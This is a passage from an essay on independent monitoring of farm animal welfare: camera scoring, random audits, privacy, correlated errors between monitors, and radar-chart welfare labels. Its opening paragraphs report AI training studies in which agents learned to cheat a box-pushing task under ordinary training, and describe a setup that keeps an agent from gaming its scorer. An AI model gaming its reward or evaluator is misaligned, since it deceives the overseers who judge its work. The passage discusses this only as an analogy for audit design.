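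Ratings from software may be cheaper than ratings from people, but the evidence for them is thin. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while training with approval from an ideal overseer led to none. In a small pilot, he replaced the ideal overseer with a model that had learned to approve or disapprove. The best version never cheated, but it did the box-pushing task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original programs, so it had little chance to learn to cheat.

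*DeepInnovator* (2026) uses a related division of labour to train an AI research agent. One model suggests improvements and another alone decides whether the work got better, so the agent cannot raise its score by echoing the first model's phrases. On a farm, one model could recommend changes to the barn while a separate one scored the results. The recommender could still learn whatever mistakes the scoring model makes, so a person would need to examine some of the animals.

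### Objections from farms and auditors

The usual objection to separate monitoring is its cost, which falls hardest on small farms if every farm must buy the same camera. A levy per cow could instead fund random visits, so that larger farms pay more. Suppose each visit costs £400 and a scheme of 1,000 farms checks 100 of them a year. The bill is £40,000, or 20p per cow if the farms average 200 cows. A farm with 100 cows would pay £20 a year and one with 1,000 cows would pay £200. Random visits provide far less information than a camera, but they may be enough to keep reports roughly honest.

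Schillings and colleagues cite research on electronic sheep tags in which outside pressure made farmers trust the technology less and see it as a burden. A scheme could let farms choose how to measure lameness rather than require one technology, as the scheme Schillings and colleagues studied intended to, and apply the same back-check to all of them. An accurate camera would then protect a farm, because its rivals could no longer under-report lameness without risk.

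Farmers also reasonably worry about privacy. In a survey of 880 Australian crop farmers cited by Schillings and colleagues, only 34% saw themselves as the main beneficiaries of data collection. One of the British dairy farmers thought compulsory uploading of lameness scores would be so sensitive that it "just could not be happening". Video also shows workers, who have not agreed to appear in public.

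A custodian could hold the video, release only the randomly chosen hours, and only to the assessor, and delete the rest after a fixed period. The public would then have to trust the custodian. New Zealand is debating public access to footage from its fishing boats, and WWF-New Zealand's *Demand more cameras on fishing boats* reports a government proposal to restrict access under the country's freedom of information law. Publishing each farm's scores while keeping the video private would meet most of the public's interest without exposing the workers.

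Two monitors may miss the same problems even if different companies own them. Tuyttens and colleagues describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because nearly all the wolf pictures had snow in the background. A second program trained on the same pictures would probably agree with it. Suppose two lameness programs each miss 30 of 100 lame cows. If their errors are unrelated, they will have about 9 missed cows in common. If both learned from vets who overlook the same kind of limp, they could miss the same 30, and their close agreement would look like proof of accuracy. A scheme can test for this by having a vet examine the feet of some cows that both programs classify as sound.

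Auditors can become dependent on the fund that hires them or on the farm's software. A scorer who gets all his work from one fund will hesitate to displease it, and producers may hold most of the seats on its board. Assigning scorers at random makes them less dependent on individual farms but no less dependent on the fund, so somebody outside the industry should choose the back-checkers and publish their results. To avoid depending on the software, auditors need to sample from the whole herd, not only the cows that the farm's camera has flagged.

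Independent monitoring doesn't fix an indicator that measures the wrong thing. An outside laboratory could record hens' calls honestly for years without anybody knowing whether the calls reflect welfare. A scheme that wants its assessors to agree may come to favour measures such as the cleanliness of drinkers, which is easy to check and hard to dispute. Before the scheme pays for separation, it should compare its indicator with a more direct measure of the animal's condition, for example by checking gait scores against foot lesions.

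### Several scores side by side

Even valid indicators can conflict, because people disagree about what welfare is. Werkheiser, in *The shape of welfare*, gives the example of letting chickens outside. They can hunt for insects and satisfy their curiosity, but they face more disease and predators, and a hawk overhead frightens them. To combine these effects into a single score, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

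Werkheiser proposes showing the values separately on a radar chart, where each welfare measure has its own line running out from the centre. Joining the scores makes a shape, and conflicting measures can sit on opposite sides. A shopper could look on an egg box for the shape that matches their priorities, or follow a link to the data behind it. Werkheiser prefers this to a report card, which might lead people to think that a farm could get top marks in everything.

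He expects several objections. Animal rights activists may say that the chart makes killing animals look respectable, and he replies that the animals still benefit from better conditions in the meantime. Some shoppers will find the chart too complicated and others too simple. Producers may fear extra work, regulation and the loss of trade secrets, so he suggests a voluntary label with outside assessment, like organic certification, or compensation if the public decides to make it compulsory.

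Separate scores would have revealed the lameness in the Dutch herd where 29% of cows were severely lame, because good results on other measures could not have hidden it. They do not make any one reading harder to falsify, and the choice of measures still matters, since an aspect of welfare that no sensor measures may be left off the chart. A buyer who wants to pay for welfare also needs a rule for converting the scores into a payment. Adding them into a single number would again let good results hide bad ones. The buyer could instead set a minimum for each measure and pay for improvements above it only when the farm meets every minimum.

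Another flaw in the radar chart is that the size of a shape depends on the order of the lines. Werkheiser hopes that people will work to increase the overall size of the shapes, but reordering the lines can change it without any change in the scores. A farm that scores 10 for health, 10 for comfort, 2 for company and 2 for natural behaviour gets a shape with an area of 72 if the lines are in that order, but 40 if comfort and company swap places. A bar chart would show the same scores without this problem.
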